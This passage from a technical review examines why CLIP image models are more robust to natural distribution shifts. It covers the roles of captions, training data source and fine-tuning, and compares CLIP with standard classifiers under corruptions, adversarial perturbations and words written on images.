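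On ImageNetV2, the CLIP ResNet-50 is more robust than the standard ResNet-50 but less accurate. Its clean accuracy is 59.9%, and the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts a score of about 46% on ImageNetV2 for a model at that level. It scores 52.6%, so it has roughly 6 points of effective robustness. The standard ResNet-50 is still 10 points more accurate on ImageNetV2.

Raw accuracy looks even less favourable to CLIP when the supervised models also have extra data. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared supervised and CLIP versions of a transformer and a modern convolutional network. The supervised versions were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, where both reached 85.5%. The CLIP versions learned from 400 million pairs in LAION, a public collection of web images and their texts, and reached 67.0% and 66.3%. The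 supervised models were more accurate on most of the ImageNet variants tested, but the CLIP models were more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

This doesn't contradict Radford and colleagues, because the supervised models started with an 18-point lead in clean accuracy and the comparison doesn't correct for it. But if a task uses ImageNet's classes and the images are mostly ordinary photographs, a well-trained supervised model is probably the better choice, even though its accuracy drops more under distribution shift. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that the supervised models benefit from having been fine-tuned on the same classes that the test sets use.

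They also used ImageNet-X, which labels validation images by factors such as pose, lighting and occlusion. For each factor, they divided a model's error rate on the affected images by its overall error rate, and CLIP had the lower ratios. But this measure favours less accurate models. The ratio can reach 6.9 for a model that is wrong on 14.5% of all images, but only 3.0 for one that is wrong on 33%.

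*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) avoided that problem by fitting trend lines, as the 2020 survey did. The paper compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers on ten of the ImageNet-X factors, using images from the ImageNet validation set. CLIP was more robust on six factors, including shape, texture and small objects. It was less robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about equal on backgrounds.

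### Captions or images?

CLIP was the first type of model to show large gains on these shifts, and its training on language was a natural explanation. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this explanation against four others: the number of training images, their source, the text prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss.

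Testing the effect of captions required images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet has labels, and many of its photographs came from Flickr, where users had given them titles, descriptions and tags. The standard release omits this text, but an older release lists a web address for each image. Fang and colleagues started from its 14.2 million addresses and kept those that pointed to Flickr and belonged to the standard 1,000 classes, which left 642,147 images. They then removed images that weren't in the standard training set and texts with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, pairs 463,622 training images with their original text. For 94% of them, the text contains the class name.

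The captions are much messier than labels, which makes them a fair sample of the text CLIP learns from. For example, one photograph of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and a description of about 180 words.

Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model on these images and captions, and the same image network with a linear classifier on the images and their class labels. On most of the natural shifts, both models followed the same line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy. The captions added no effective robustness, and neither model came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

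Half a million captions may be too few for a model to benefit fully from language. To check this, they replaced the untrained text encoder with the one from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions, and trained a new image encoder alongside it. Clean accuracy rose but effective robustness did not, whether they froze the text encoder or kept training it.

Low accuracy alone can't explain why the CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions showed no effective robustness. With titles, descriptions and tags as captions, that model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. But a CLIP model with 37.9% accuracy did show effective robustness after training on YFCC-15M, the roughly 15 million Flickr images in the YFCC collection that have English titles or descriptions.

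Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on the same collection, keeping CLIP's images but removing most of the language. They pre-trained a vision transformer on the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches altered views of the same image. To get class labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose text matched exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the network on these images as an ordinary classifier, with no text encoder.

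This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's, so nearly all of the robustness gain remained without a language model. The captions were still used, but only to assign labels through a text search.

Self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, had little or no effective robustness. The same kind of contrastive objective was associated with robustness when training on YFCC images but not on ImageNet images, so the loss is unlikely to be the cause. Prompts don't seem to be the cause either. In over a hundred experiments with different templates and class names, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering clean accuracy. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect.

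The evidence on dataset size is less direct. Fang and colleagues rule out size as an explanation because training on random subsets leaves effective robustness unchanged, but this is weak evidence about much larger collections. Tu and colleagues tested CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images, and all of them followed the same trend on the ImageNet-X factors. Models trained on OpenAI's own collection followed a different one. At least on this test, the trend depended on the source of the images rather than their number, which varied 25-fold across the LAION sets.

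Captions still matter in practice. Paying people to assign a billion varied images to classes would be difficult, but many images on the web already come with text. Fang and colleagues think that language makes it possible to collect diverse data, and that this diversity improves robustness.

### Which clean test set?

If CLIP's gain comes from the source of its images, the objection Shi and colleagues raised with CIFAR-10 also applies to CLIP. CLIP may look robust only because the clean test set, ImageNet, doesn't match its training data.

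They built clean test sets from YFCC and LAION by matching captions to ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced set of images. When they used ImageNet as the clean test set, models trained on YFCC were mostly above the line on ImageNetV2. With the YFCC test set, models trained on ImageNet were mostly above it instead.

Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

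$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit. The trend line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is a model's height above that plane. The table shows what this does to two groups of zero-shot models trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues trained the small ones themselves on up to 15 million pairs. The others come from OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP.

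| Shifted test set | Small LAION models, ImageNet as the only clean test | Small LAION models, both clean tests | OpenCLIP, ImageNet as the only clean test | OpenCLIP, both clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.3 |

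With both clean tests, the small LAION models lose all of their average effective robustness and the OpenCLIP models lose about 94% of theirs. For small models trained on YFCC, it falls by about 70%, from 2.6 points to 0.8, and the remainder is about the same size as the standard deviation across those models. The plane also fits much better than the line. On ImageNet-R, when LAION models are in the comparison, the plane explains 98% of the variation and the line explains 22%.

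This is a strong result, but someone who needs to classify drawings will still do better with CLIP than with an ImageNet classifier of equal ImageNet accuracy. Shi and colleagues find that CLIP doesn't generalize unusually well beyond its own training data. This fits well with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the data is responsible for CLIP's advantage, since correcting for the training data should remove an advantage that came from it.

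One objection to the method is that the LAION test set is itself a shifted test set for a model trained on ImageNet. The plane therefore uses accuracy on one shift to help predict accuracy on another, so a better fit is unsurprising. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are closer to each other than to a set of sketches. That is reasonable for most photographs, but less so if LAION contains many drawings. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

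Crabbé and colleagues mention another paper's finding that no model stands out for robustness when YFCC-15M is a source distribution, but they keep ImageNet as their reference. With that reference, they say, most zero-shot CLIP models are without doubt much more robust than supervised ones. The two papers differ mainly on which comparison is useful.

### Test-like images in the training data

A more worrying possibility is that CLIP's training set includes the test images, or close copies of them. Both the training set and the natural shift datasets contain images from the web.

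Wang and colleagues looked for such overlap by comparing test and training images with one of CLIP's image encoders. They removed test images whose similarity to a training image exceeded a threshold, then measured accuracy on the rest. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic test set whose altered images are unlikely to appear on the web. They conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's natural robustness.

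The evidence that CLIP memorized test images is fairly weak. OpenAI hasn't released the training set, so the paper could only search YFCC, which it describes as a small subset of that set. YFCC and ImageNetV2 both come from Flickr, so their overlap may be unusually high. A drop in accuracy after removing test images with close matches in YFCC also doesn't show that CLIP had memorized them. Such images are probably typical pictures of their subject, which are easy for any model, so removing them leaves a harder test. Running a standard ImageNet classifier on the same reduced test set would help to distinguish memorization from a harder test.

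Changing the training set is a more direct test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are, then trained CLIP on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet models of matching performance. Most of the gain therefore remains without those images, so near-copies of test images can't be its main cause.

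The experiment doesn't settle the concern about drawings in web-scale training sets, because removing the closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch doesn't remove every sketch. CLIP's biggest and most consistent gains are on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, as one would expect if familiarity with the style mattered. To test how well CLIP handles a style it has never seen, researchers would need to train it on a dataset without that style.

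### What fine-tuning does to the gain

CLIP's robustness also depends on how its classifier is built. Radford and colleagues froze the image encoder of the best CLIP model and trained a new linear classifier on its features for the ImageNet training images. Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points, from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2. It fell most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9), and barely changed on the video sets.

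Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared as a result, even though its accuracy on the shifted images stayed nearly the same. Its clean accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, and a gain that large should have come with much higher accuracy on the shifted images.

Only the linear weights changed, not the encoder, so damage to the image features can't be the reason. The new weights probably rely on anything that predicts the label in ImageNet, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere, such as a background that often accompanies a certain object. Weights that come from text weren't fitted to ImageNet, so they couldn't pick up its particular patterns. This would also explain why ImageNetV2 was the exception, since it repeats ImageNet's collection process and probably shares many of those patterns. Radford and colleagues raise this possibility but say they have no confident answer.

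Radford and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples per class, from one to 128 and then the full training set. Effective robustness fell as the number grew. A classifier fitted to 16 examples per class matches zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but is notably less robust. Both use the same image features, so some of zero-shot CLIP's robustness must come from how it gets its classifier weights.

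Fine-tuning on ImageNet may help explain the small gains in the 2020 survey. Researchers usually released models trained on Instagram or JFT-300M only after this step, which could have hidden robustness that the models had before it. Radford and colleagues encouraged the groups behind these models to test them without fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning changes the image encoder as well. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned a range of CLIP models on ImageNet and found a smaller loss of effective robustness than the linear classifier results would imply. Models from nearly all pre-training datasets kept a significant amount of it, while supervised models trained only on ImageNet had none.

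In many robust zero-shot models, a few components of the image representation are orders of magnitude larger than the average. Fine-tuning removes these outliers, and models that were never robust don't have them. This is a correlation in one set of models, so the outliers may help diagnose robustness without causing it.

Tu and colleagues tested models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Zero-shot CLIP relied on shape more than other models did, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet it relied on shape about as much as other models with extra pre-training data. Sketches preserve an object's shape but remove most of its texture, so relying more on texture could plausibly hurt accuracy on them.

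Averaging weights can restore some of the lost robustness. WiSE-FT, a method from Wortsman and others, takes the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, and those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$, and uses

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning had changed only the linear classifier, this would be the same as averaging the two models' class scores. The result could then use what the fine-tuned model learned about ImageNet while the text-based weights limited its reliance on patterns found only there. When the encoder changes too, the equivalence is only approximate.

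Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their small CLIP models both in the ordinary way and with WiSE-FT. With ImageNet as the only clean test, the LAION models' effective robustness averaged −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 after WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-R, it was −4.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.1 after WiSE-FT. The 8.3-point average for WiSE-FT exceeded the 6.0-point average of the small zero-shot models, although that group includes weak models trained on subsets of the data. For the YFCC models, the averages were −1.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.3 after WiSE-FT.

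Some of this advantage remains when the prediction uses both clean accuracies. The LAION models then have an average advantage of 2.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 with WiSE-FT, with most of the latter coming from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from the WiSE-FT result. Their method requires a clean test set that matches each model's training data, and it is unclear which test set would match a network whose weights are the average of two other networks' weights.

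## The same CLIP models under corruptions and attacks

Wang and colleagues also evaluated the CLIP models from their natural-shift tests on three synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. The full benchmark, RoZ ("Robustness on Zero-shot"), includes both a CLIP model and a standard classifier for four architectures (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16). The table shows selected results for ResNet-50. The three attacks in the table have a budget of 8/255.

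| Test | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unmodified | 76.13% | 59.85% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.05% | 60.51% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.81% | 22.75% |
| ImageNet-C, average accuracy | 39.17% | 26.67% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 20.24% | 12.71% |
| BIM, a white-box attack | 0.10% | 0% |
| NES, a black-box attack | 57.90% | 30.50% |
| MIM, transferred from another model | 47.90% | 52.30% |
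| Wrong class names written on the image | 68.66% | 22.61% |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A doesn't carry over to most of the other tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is significantly less robust to synthetic shifts and attacks, with an average drop of 11.8%. But the CLIP models score about 16 points lower on unmodified images, which could account for a drop of that size. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness on these tests as comparable to that of standard models, and only its relative robustness as lower. The individual tests are more informative than the average.

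### Corruptions

The appendix gives ImageNet-C results for all four pairs. Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean images roughly adjusts for CLIP's lower clean accuracy.

| Architecture | Standard, clean | Standard, corrupted | Share kept | CLIP, clean | CLIP, corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.2% | 51% | 59.9% | 26.7% | 45% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 44.1% | 57% | 62.3% | 32.1% | 51% |
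| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 50.8% | 65% | 63.4% | 40.3% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 60.1% | 71% | 68.4% | 43.9% | 64% |

CLIP keeps a slightly smaller share in three pairs and about the same share in the fourth. It compares much better by this measure than by raw accuracy, but it still shows no gain, whereas the CLIP ResNets made large gains on the natural shifts.

CLIP's disadvantage depends on the type of corruption. For ResNet-50, it is 21 points under JPEG compression and 17 each under pixelation and elastic distortion, but 7 under fog and 6 under reduced contrast. The ViT-B/16 pair shows the same pattern. One possible reason is that web images include many low-contrast pictures, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suggest in the study discussed below. That can't be the whole explanation, since JPEG compression is also very common on the web.

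ImageNet-P, another of the synthetic tests, measures how often a model's prediction changes as a corruption shifts gradually from frame to frame. A score of 100 means that its predictions change as often as AlexNet's. The standard ResNet-50 scores 58 and CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 114, while the standard ViT-B/16 scores 33 and CLIP's scores 65. By this measure, CLIP's predictions are about twice as unstable. The zero-shot classifier may be partly responsible, because its weights were not fitted to separate ImageNet's many similar classes, and a small change in the image can reverse the order of two classes with nearly equal scores.

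Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, seem to contradict RoZ. They tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including noise, blur and rotation. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 broad categories. CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder came close to human accuracy, but with a ResNet-50 encoder its results were "astonishingly poor".

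Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, since most of the standard models in that study were convolutional networks. In RoZ, CLIP's ViT-B/32 also slightly outscores the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C (40.3% against 39.2%), even though its clean accuracy is 13 points lower. But it scores well below a standard ViT-B/32 (50.8%), so much of CLIP's resistance to distortion probably comes from the transformer. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, likewise found in a study of 84 zero-shot CLIP models that the encoder's architecture matters for robustness to 3D corruptions, which imitate effects such as a camera focused at the wrong distance.

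### Noise and low resolution

If the zero-shot classifier were the only problem, CLIP's image features should do well with a different classifier. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested this by linear probing on 15 bird classes from ImageNet. They compared CLIP's features with those of ordinary ImageNet networks, using a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 of each kind. They tested the classifiers on images with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, and on images shrunk and enlarged again to remove detail.

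The ImageNet features were generally more robust to both changes. The gap was small under mild distortion and grew as the distortion strengthened. This comparison favours the ImageNet networks, though, because they had already learned these 15 classes from labelled images.

Handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset are a more neutral test, since neither CLIP nor an ImageNet network specializes in them. On clean digits, a linear classifier on CLIP's ResNet-50 features did as well as a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. At the weakest of ten noise levels, it was already more than 40 points behind. ImageNet features were also less robust to the noise than the model trained from scratch. On rotated digits, the pre-trained models were only slightly worse than that model at small angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because rotated objects are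 common in the pre-training data and Gaussian noise is rare.

In these experiments the linear classifiers had trained mainly on clean images, so they might have relied on features that noise destroys even when more robust ones were available. *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (2021) avoids this problem by training the linear classifier on images with noise of standard deviation σ.

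| Noise | CLIP features | ImageNet ResNet-101 features |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| σ = 0.3 | 25.1% | 50.8% |
| σ = 0.5 | 7.7% | 25.2% |

The two sets of features are equally good under light noise, but CLIP's degrade far more under heavy noise. Even a linear classifier fitted to noisy images can't recover the class from CLIP's features, so the weakness must be at least partly in the image encoder. It isn't clear that learning from captions causes this weakness, because the two encoders also differ in their training images, and an ImageNet network again has the advantage if the test images come from ImageNet.

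### Attacks

RoZ uses 1,000 random ImageNet validation images for its attacks, apart from the test with written class names. Four attacks are white-box: FGSM, BIM (PGD without the random start), MIM (BIM with momentum) and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and moves the image towards it. At 8/255, BIM, MIM and DeepFool reduce the accuracy of every ResNet, standard or CLIP, to at most 0.2%. The standard transformers do slightly better. For example, the standard ViT-B/32 has 9.3% accuracy under DeepFool, while the CLIP version has 0%.

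Most scores are so close to zero that the size of the smallest successful perturbation is more informative. Under DeepFool, the median is 0.0020 (about 0.5/255) for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.0002 (about 0.05/255) for CLIP's ResNet-50, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel. Fooling CLIP would therefore take only a tenth of the change, though both changes are far too small for a person to see.

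Some of this tenfold difference is an artefact of clean accuracy. The paper takes the median over all images, and those that a model already gets wrong appear to count as zero. This would explain why one transferred attack leaves the standard ResNet-50 with 49.6% accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) and a median of 0.032. CLIP gets 40% of images wrong before any attack. If we rank the images each model gets right from most to least fragile, the overall median falls about a sixth of the way up for CLIP and a third of the way up for the standard network, so CLIP is judged on an image closer to the fragile end of its ranking. Taking the median over correctly classified images only, as Liu and colleagues do, would avoid this.

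RoZ's best evidence that CLIP is easier to attack comes from the black-box attacks NES and SPSA. Both estimate the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image. NES lowers the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from about 76% to 57.9%, a loss of 18 points, and the CLIP ResNet-50's from about 60% to 30.5%, a loss of 29. CLIP also loses more in the other three pairs, and SPSA gives nearly the same results. These scores are well above zero, and the models differ more under attack than in clean accuracy.

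NES fails to fool the standard ResNet-50 on 57.9% of images in the 20 or fewer steps that RoZ allows, but BIM fools it on nearly all of those images within the same perturbation budget. The NES result therefore measures how hard it is to find a successful perturbation, rather than whether one exists. That still matters to someone defending a model whose weights are secret.

The transfer attacks give mixed results. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-152 and applied them to the other models. CLIP's ResNet-101 was 4 to 10 points more accurate than the standard one under all four attacks. For ResNet-50, the standard model was ahead by 1 or 2 points under FGSM and BIM, and CLIP was ahead by 2 to 4 points under MIM and DIM, which randomly transforms the image. With 1,000 images, the sampling error of each score is about 1.6 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

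CLIP's advantage here may have little to do with robustness. Perturbations tend to transfer well between models, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this could be because models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. A ResNet-152 classifier is more similar to the standard ResNets than to CLIP. The transformers are less similar to the ResNet-152, and the transferred attacks barely affect them. FGSM lowers the accuracy of both versions of ViT-B/32 by about 2 points, so the 15-point gap between them is just the gap in clean accuracy.

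RoZ repeats the attacks on CIFAR-10, where the standard models are ImageNet networks with a new linear classifier. Wang and colleagues report a similar trend, but their figures for the ResNets show the opposite trend. Under NES, the standard ResNet-50 scores 1.1% and CLIP's scores 17.7%. For ResNet-101, the scores are 3.0% and 33.9%.

On CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-B/16 keeps 91.1% accuracy under white-box BIM at 8/255 but 0% under DeepFool. An undefended network can't be that robust, so BIM almost certainly failed, possibly because of the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein described. Any average that includes this score overstates the standard models' robustness. AutoAttack was designed to catch such failures, but RoZ doesn't use it.

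### Were the standard transformers also pre-trained?

RoZ describes its standard models as trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The ResNet-50's 76.1% is the usual score for that training, but the ViT-B/16's 84.2% looks too high for a transformer of that size trained on that dataset's 1.3 million images. The supervised ViT-B/16 that Vishniakov and colleagues tested reached a similar 85.5%, but it was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

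The names of public models make this an easy mistake. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two transformers with "imagenet1k" in their names, one of them a ViT-B/16, were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and that the label refers only to the final fine-tuning. Extra pre-training is the most likely explanation for the 84.2%, though this doesn't prove which weights Wang and colleagues used. The ViT-B/32 may also have had extra pre-training.

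If so, the ViT-B/16 pair compares two pre-trained models, one trained on class labels and then on ImageNet, the other trained only on captions. The results could still show that the first training method is better under corruption and attack, but not that pre-training makes a network less robust. If anything, they would support labelled pre-training.

The ResNet pairs compare CLIP with ImageNet-only training more cleanly, though CLIP's ResNets have a slightly modified design. In these pairs, CLIP is somewhat worse under corruptions and clearly worse under black-box attacks on ImageNet. It is level or better under most transferred attacks, and both kinds of model fail completely under the stronger white-box attacks. On this evidence, CLIP's gain on natural shifts came with no gain in adversarial robustness and possibly a small loss. The larger loss that RoZ reports depends partly on transformers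 that were probably also trained on extra data.

### Stronger attacks

Later papers attacked CLIP with smaller perturbations and better methods. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) ran the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, with 100 iterations each, on CLIP's ViT-L/14. This model is larger than any transformer in RoZ.

| Test set | Unmodified | Attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
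| ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.0% |

On ImageNet-R, the CLIP model recognized 87.9% of the paintings, cartoons and other renditions, but an invisible change to the same images reduced its accuracy to zero. Its accuracy was also zero on the ten other datasets in the study at a perturbation size of 2/255. Schlarmann and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to resist such attacks, as a later section describes.

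Even a budget of 2/255 is too large to measure an undefended CLIP model's robustness. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used a budget of 1/255 and averaged over several datasets. The original CLIP kept 17.38% accuracy under 10-step PGD but only 1.74% under AutoAttack. PGD, the weaker attack, made CLIP look ten times as robust as AutoAttack did, much as the 10-step attack had overstated the robustness of the Instagram model in Orhan's experiment.

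A weak attack probably also explains the main result in CLIP's favour. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) compared CLIP with XCiT-L12, a transformer from a public leaderboard of adversarially robust models, and found CLIP more robust. The paper calls this a quick experiment, and it used only single-step FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness. In RoZ, one of the larger CLIP models, ResNet-50x16, keeps 14.6% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but none under BIM, an iterative attack.

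These tests show that CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness at budgets of 1/255 and above. They don't show whether CLIP is more fragile than standard ImageNet classifiers, because they didn't include any. Finding out would require running AutoAttack on matched pairs of models at budgets well below 1/255, where both still classify some images correctly.

### Words written on the image

The eleventh attack in RoZ is typographic and needs no computation. For each validation image, Wang and colleagues picked a wrong class at random and wrote its name at eight fixed positions on the image. A photograph of a bald eagle, for example, has "boathouse" written on it. They call the resulting dataset ImageNet-T. The attack's success rate is the share of images that the model assigns to the written class.

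| Model | Standard, accuracy | Standard, success rate | CLIP, accuracy | CLIP, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.66% | 0.03% | 22.61% | 40.42% |
| ResNet-101 | 69.70% | 0.03% | 25.25% | 37.76% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.03% | 0.02% | 45.06% | 13.07% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.05% | 0.02% | 45.59% | 25.07% |

Lower clean accuracy can't explain this result. The standard ViT-B/16 loses about 4 points, presumably because the letters cover parts of the object, and almost never predicts the written class. CLIP's ViT-B/16 loses more than 20 points and predicts the written class for a quarter of the images. The difference is even larger between the ResNets, so the doubt about the transformers' training data doesn't affect the conclusion.

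The weakness follows from how CLIP learns. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on book covers, shop signs and packaging. An image encoder that can read these words will find the right caption more often, so the contrastive loss rewards reading. A picture of the word "boathouse" and a picture of a boathouse therefore get similar representations. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to neurons that respond to a concept whether it is written or pictured.

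In zero-shot classification, writing "boathouse" on the eagle therefore moves the image's representation towards the text representation of "boathouse". Nothing in a standard classifier's training connects those letters with boathouses, so they act only as visual clutter. Changing the prompt doesn't help much, because the classifier still compares images with class names. RoZ includes versions of CLIP with automatically learned prompts, and the ViT-B/16 version scores 45.99% on ImageNet-T, hardly better than the original.

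Like ImageNet-C, ImageNet-T is a synthetic shift rather than an adversarial attack, because nobody searches for the most damaging word for each model. The change is also large and obvious, so the results don't measure robustness to small perturbations. But they show that training on captions can create a weakness that ImageNet classifiers don't have.

More accurate CLIP models aren't necessarily safer from typographic attacks. ResNet-50x16 has the highest clean accuracy of the CLIP models in RoZ, at 70.7%, and the highest attack success rate on ImageNet-T, at 50.2%. Among the transformers, ViT-B/16 is more accurate than ViT-B/32 but picks the written class about twice as often, possibly because its smaller image patches help it recognize text.

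## Larger labelled datasets and self-supervised objectives on a fixed architecture

Comparing CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier changes several things at once. Other experiments fix the architecture and vary either the amount of labelled data or the self-supervised pre-training task.

### ImageNet-21K and masked autoencoding under natural shift

Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models for both kinds of robustness in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. The convolutional networks include ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows features from transformers. The transformers include ViT (the standard version) and Swin, which processes small regions of an image and then combines them into larger ones. Some networks trained only on the standard ImageNet dataset, while others first learned to classify ImageNet-21K images. One ResNet-50 (pre-trained with MoCo v3) and two ViTs (pre-trained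 with MAE) began with a self-supervised task on the standard ImageNet images, which changes the training without adding data.

For ViT-L, the largest ViT, average accuracy over ten test sets was 35.4% after training on ImageNet alone, 57.4% with ImageNet-21K pre-training and 53.6% with MAE. These averages understate the differences under shift because they include three sets that Liu and colleagues count as unshifted: the ImageNet validation images, the same images with revised labels, and ImageNetV2. Over the other seven, the averages were 19.8%, 46.2% and 40.9% respectively.

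Those seven datasets still mix natural and synthetic shifts, and they include ImageNet-V, which has pictures of 3D objects from difficult viewpoints chosen by an attack method. But the gain remains on the four sets of unmodified images (ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), where ViT-L averages 20% without pre-training, 51% with ImageNet-21K and 46% with MAE.

| Network | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Average over the seven shifted sets |
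|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 75.2% | 19.8 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 85.8% | 46.2 |
| ViT-L | MAE | 85.1% | 40.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.3% | 37.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21K | 86.6% | 45.8 |
| Swin-S | None | 83.2% | 30.8 |
| Swin-S | ImageNet-21K | 83.3% | 36.7 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 75.9% | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 17.7 |

The ViT-L figures overstate the effect of pre-training on robustness, because clean accuracy also rose by about 10 points. Without pre-training, this ViT-L is a poor classifier for its size, with slightly lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 despite having about 12 times as many parameters. ConvNeXt-L, trained on the same ImageNet images and also without pre-training, scored 17.8 points higher than this ViT-L on the shifted sets. Any method that made ViT-L a good ImageNet classifier would therefore probably produce most of the same gain. With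 MAE pre-training, ViT-L scores only 3.3 points higher than ConvNeXt-L on the shifted sets, and its clean accuracy is also slightly higher.

Swin-S gives a much fairer comparison, since its clean accuracy barely changed. ImageNet-21K pre-training raised its shifted average by 5.9 points, with gains of 9 to 11 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 3.4 on ObjectNet and almost nothing on Stylized ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 1.4 points, similar to the effective robustness of the better large-data models in the 2020 survey. The ConvNeXts and the larger Swin-B gained 6 to 8.5 points on the shifted average and 1.4 to 2.3 points in clean accuracy. More labelled data therefore seems to improve robustness to natural shift, but by far less than the ViT-L result suggests.

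MoCo v3 helped much less. Liu and colleagues describe it as slightly better than ordinary training, but the difference comes from ImageNet-A, where the ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1% by design and the MoCo v3 version scores 4.0%. Without ImageNet-A, the two models average 19.9 and 20.0. MoCo v3 improved accuracy on corruptions and sketches but reduced it on ObjectNet and unusual viewpoints. Its clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower, so it may have a little effective robustness.

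### The same models under AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 random validation images. They reported results for models without adversarial training only as curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, so the table gives the direction of each change but not its size.

| Change in training | Change in shifted average (points) | Robustness under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | +11.9 to +26.4 | Higher |
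| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | +5.7 to +8.3 | Higher |
| Swin, ImageNet-21K | +5.9 to +8.5 | Lower |
| ViT, MAE | +13.9 to +21.0 | Lower at large budgets, according to the main text |
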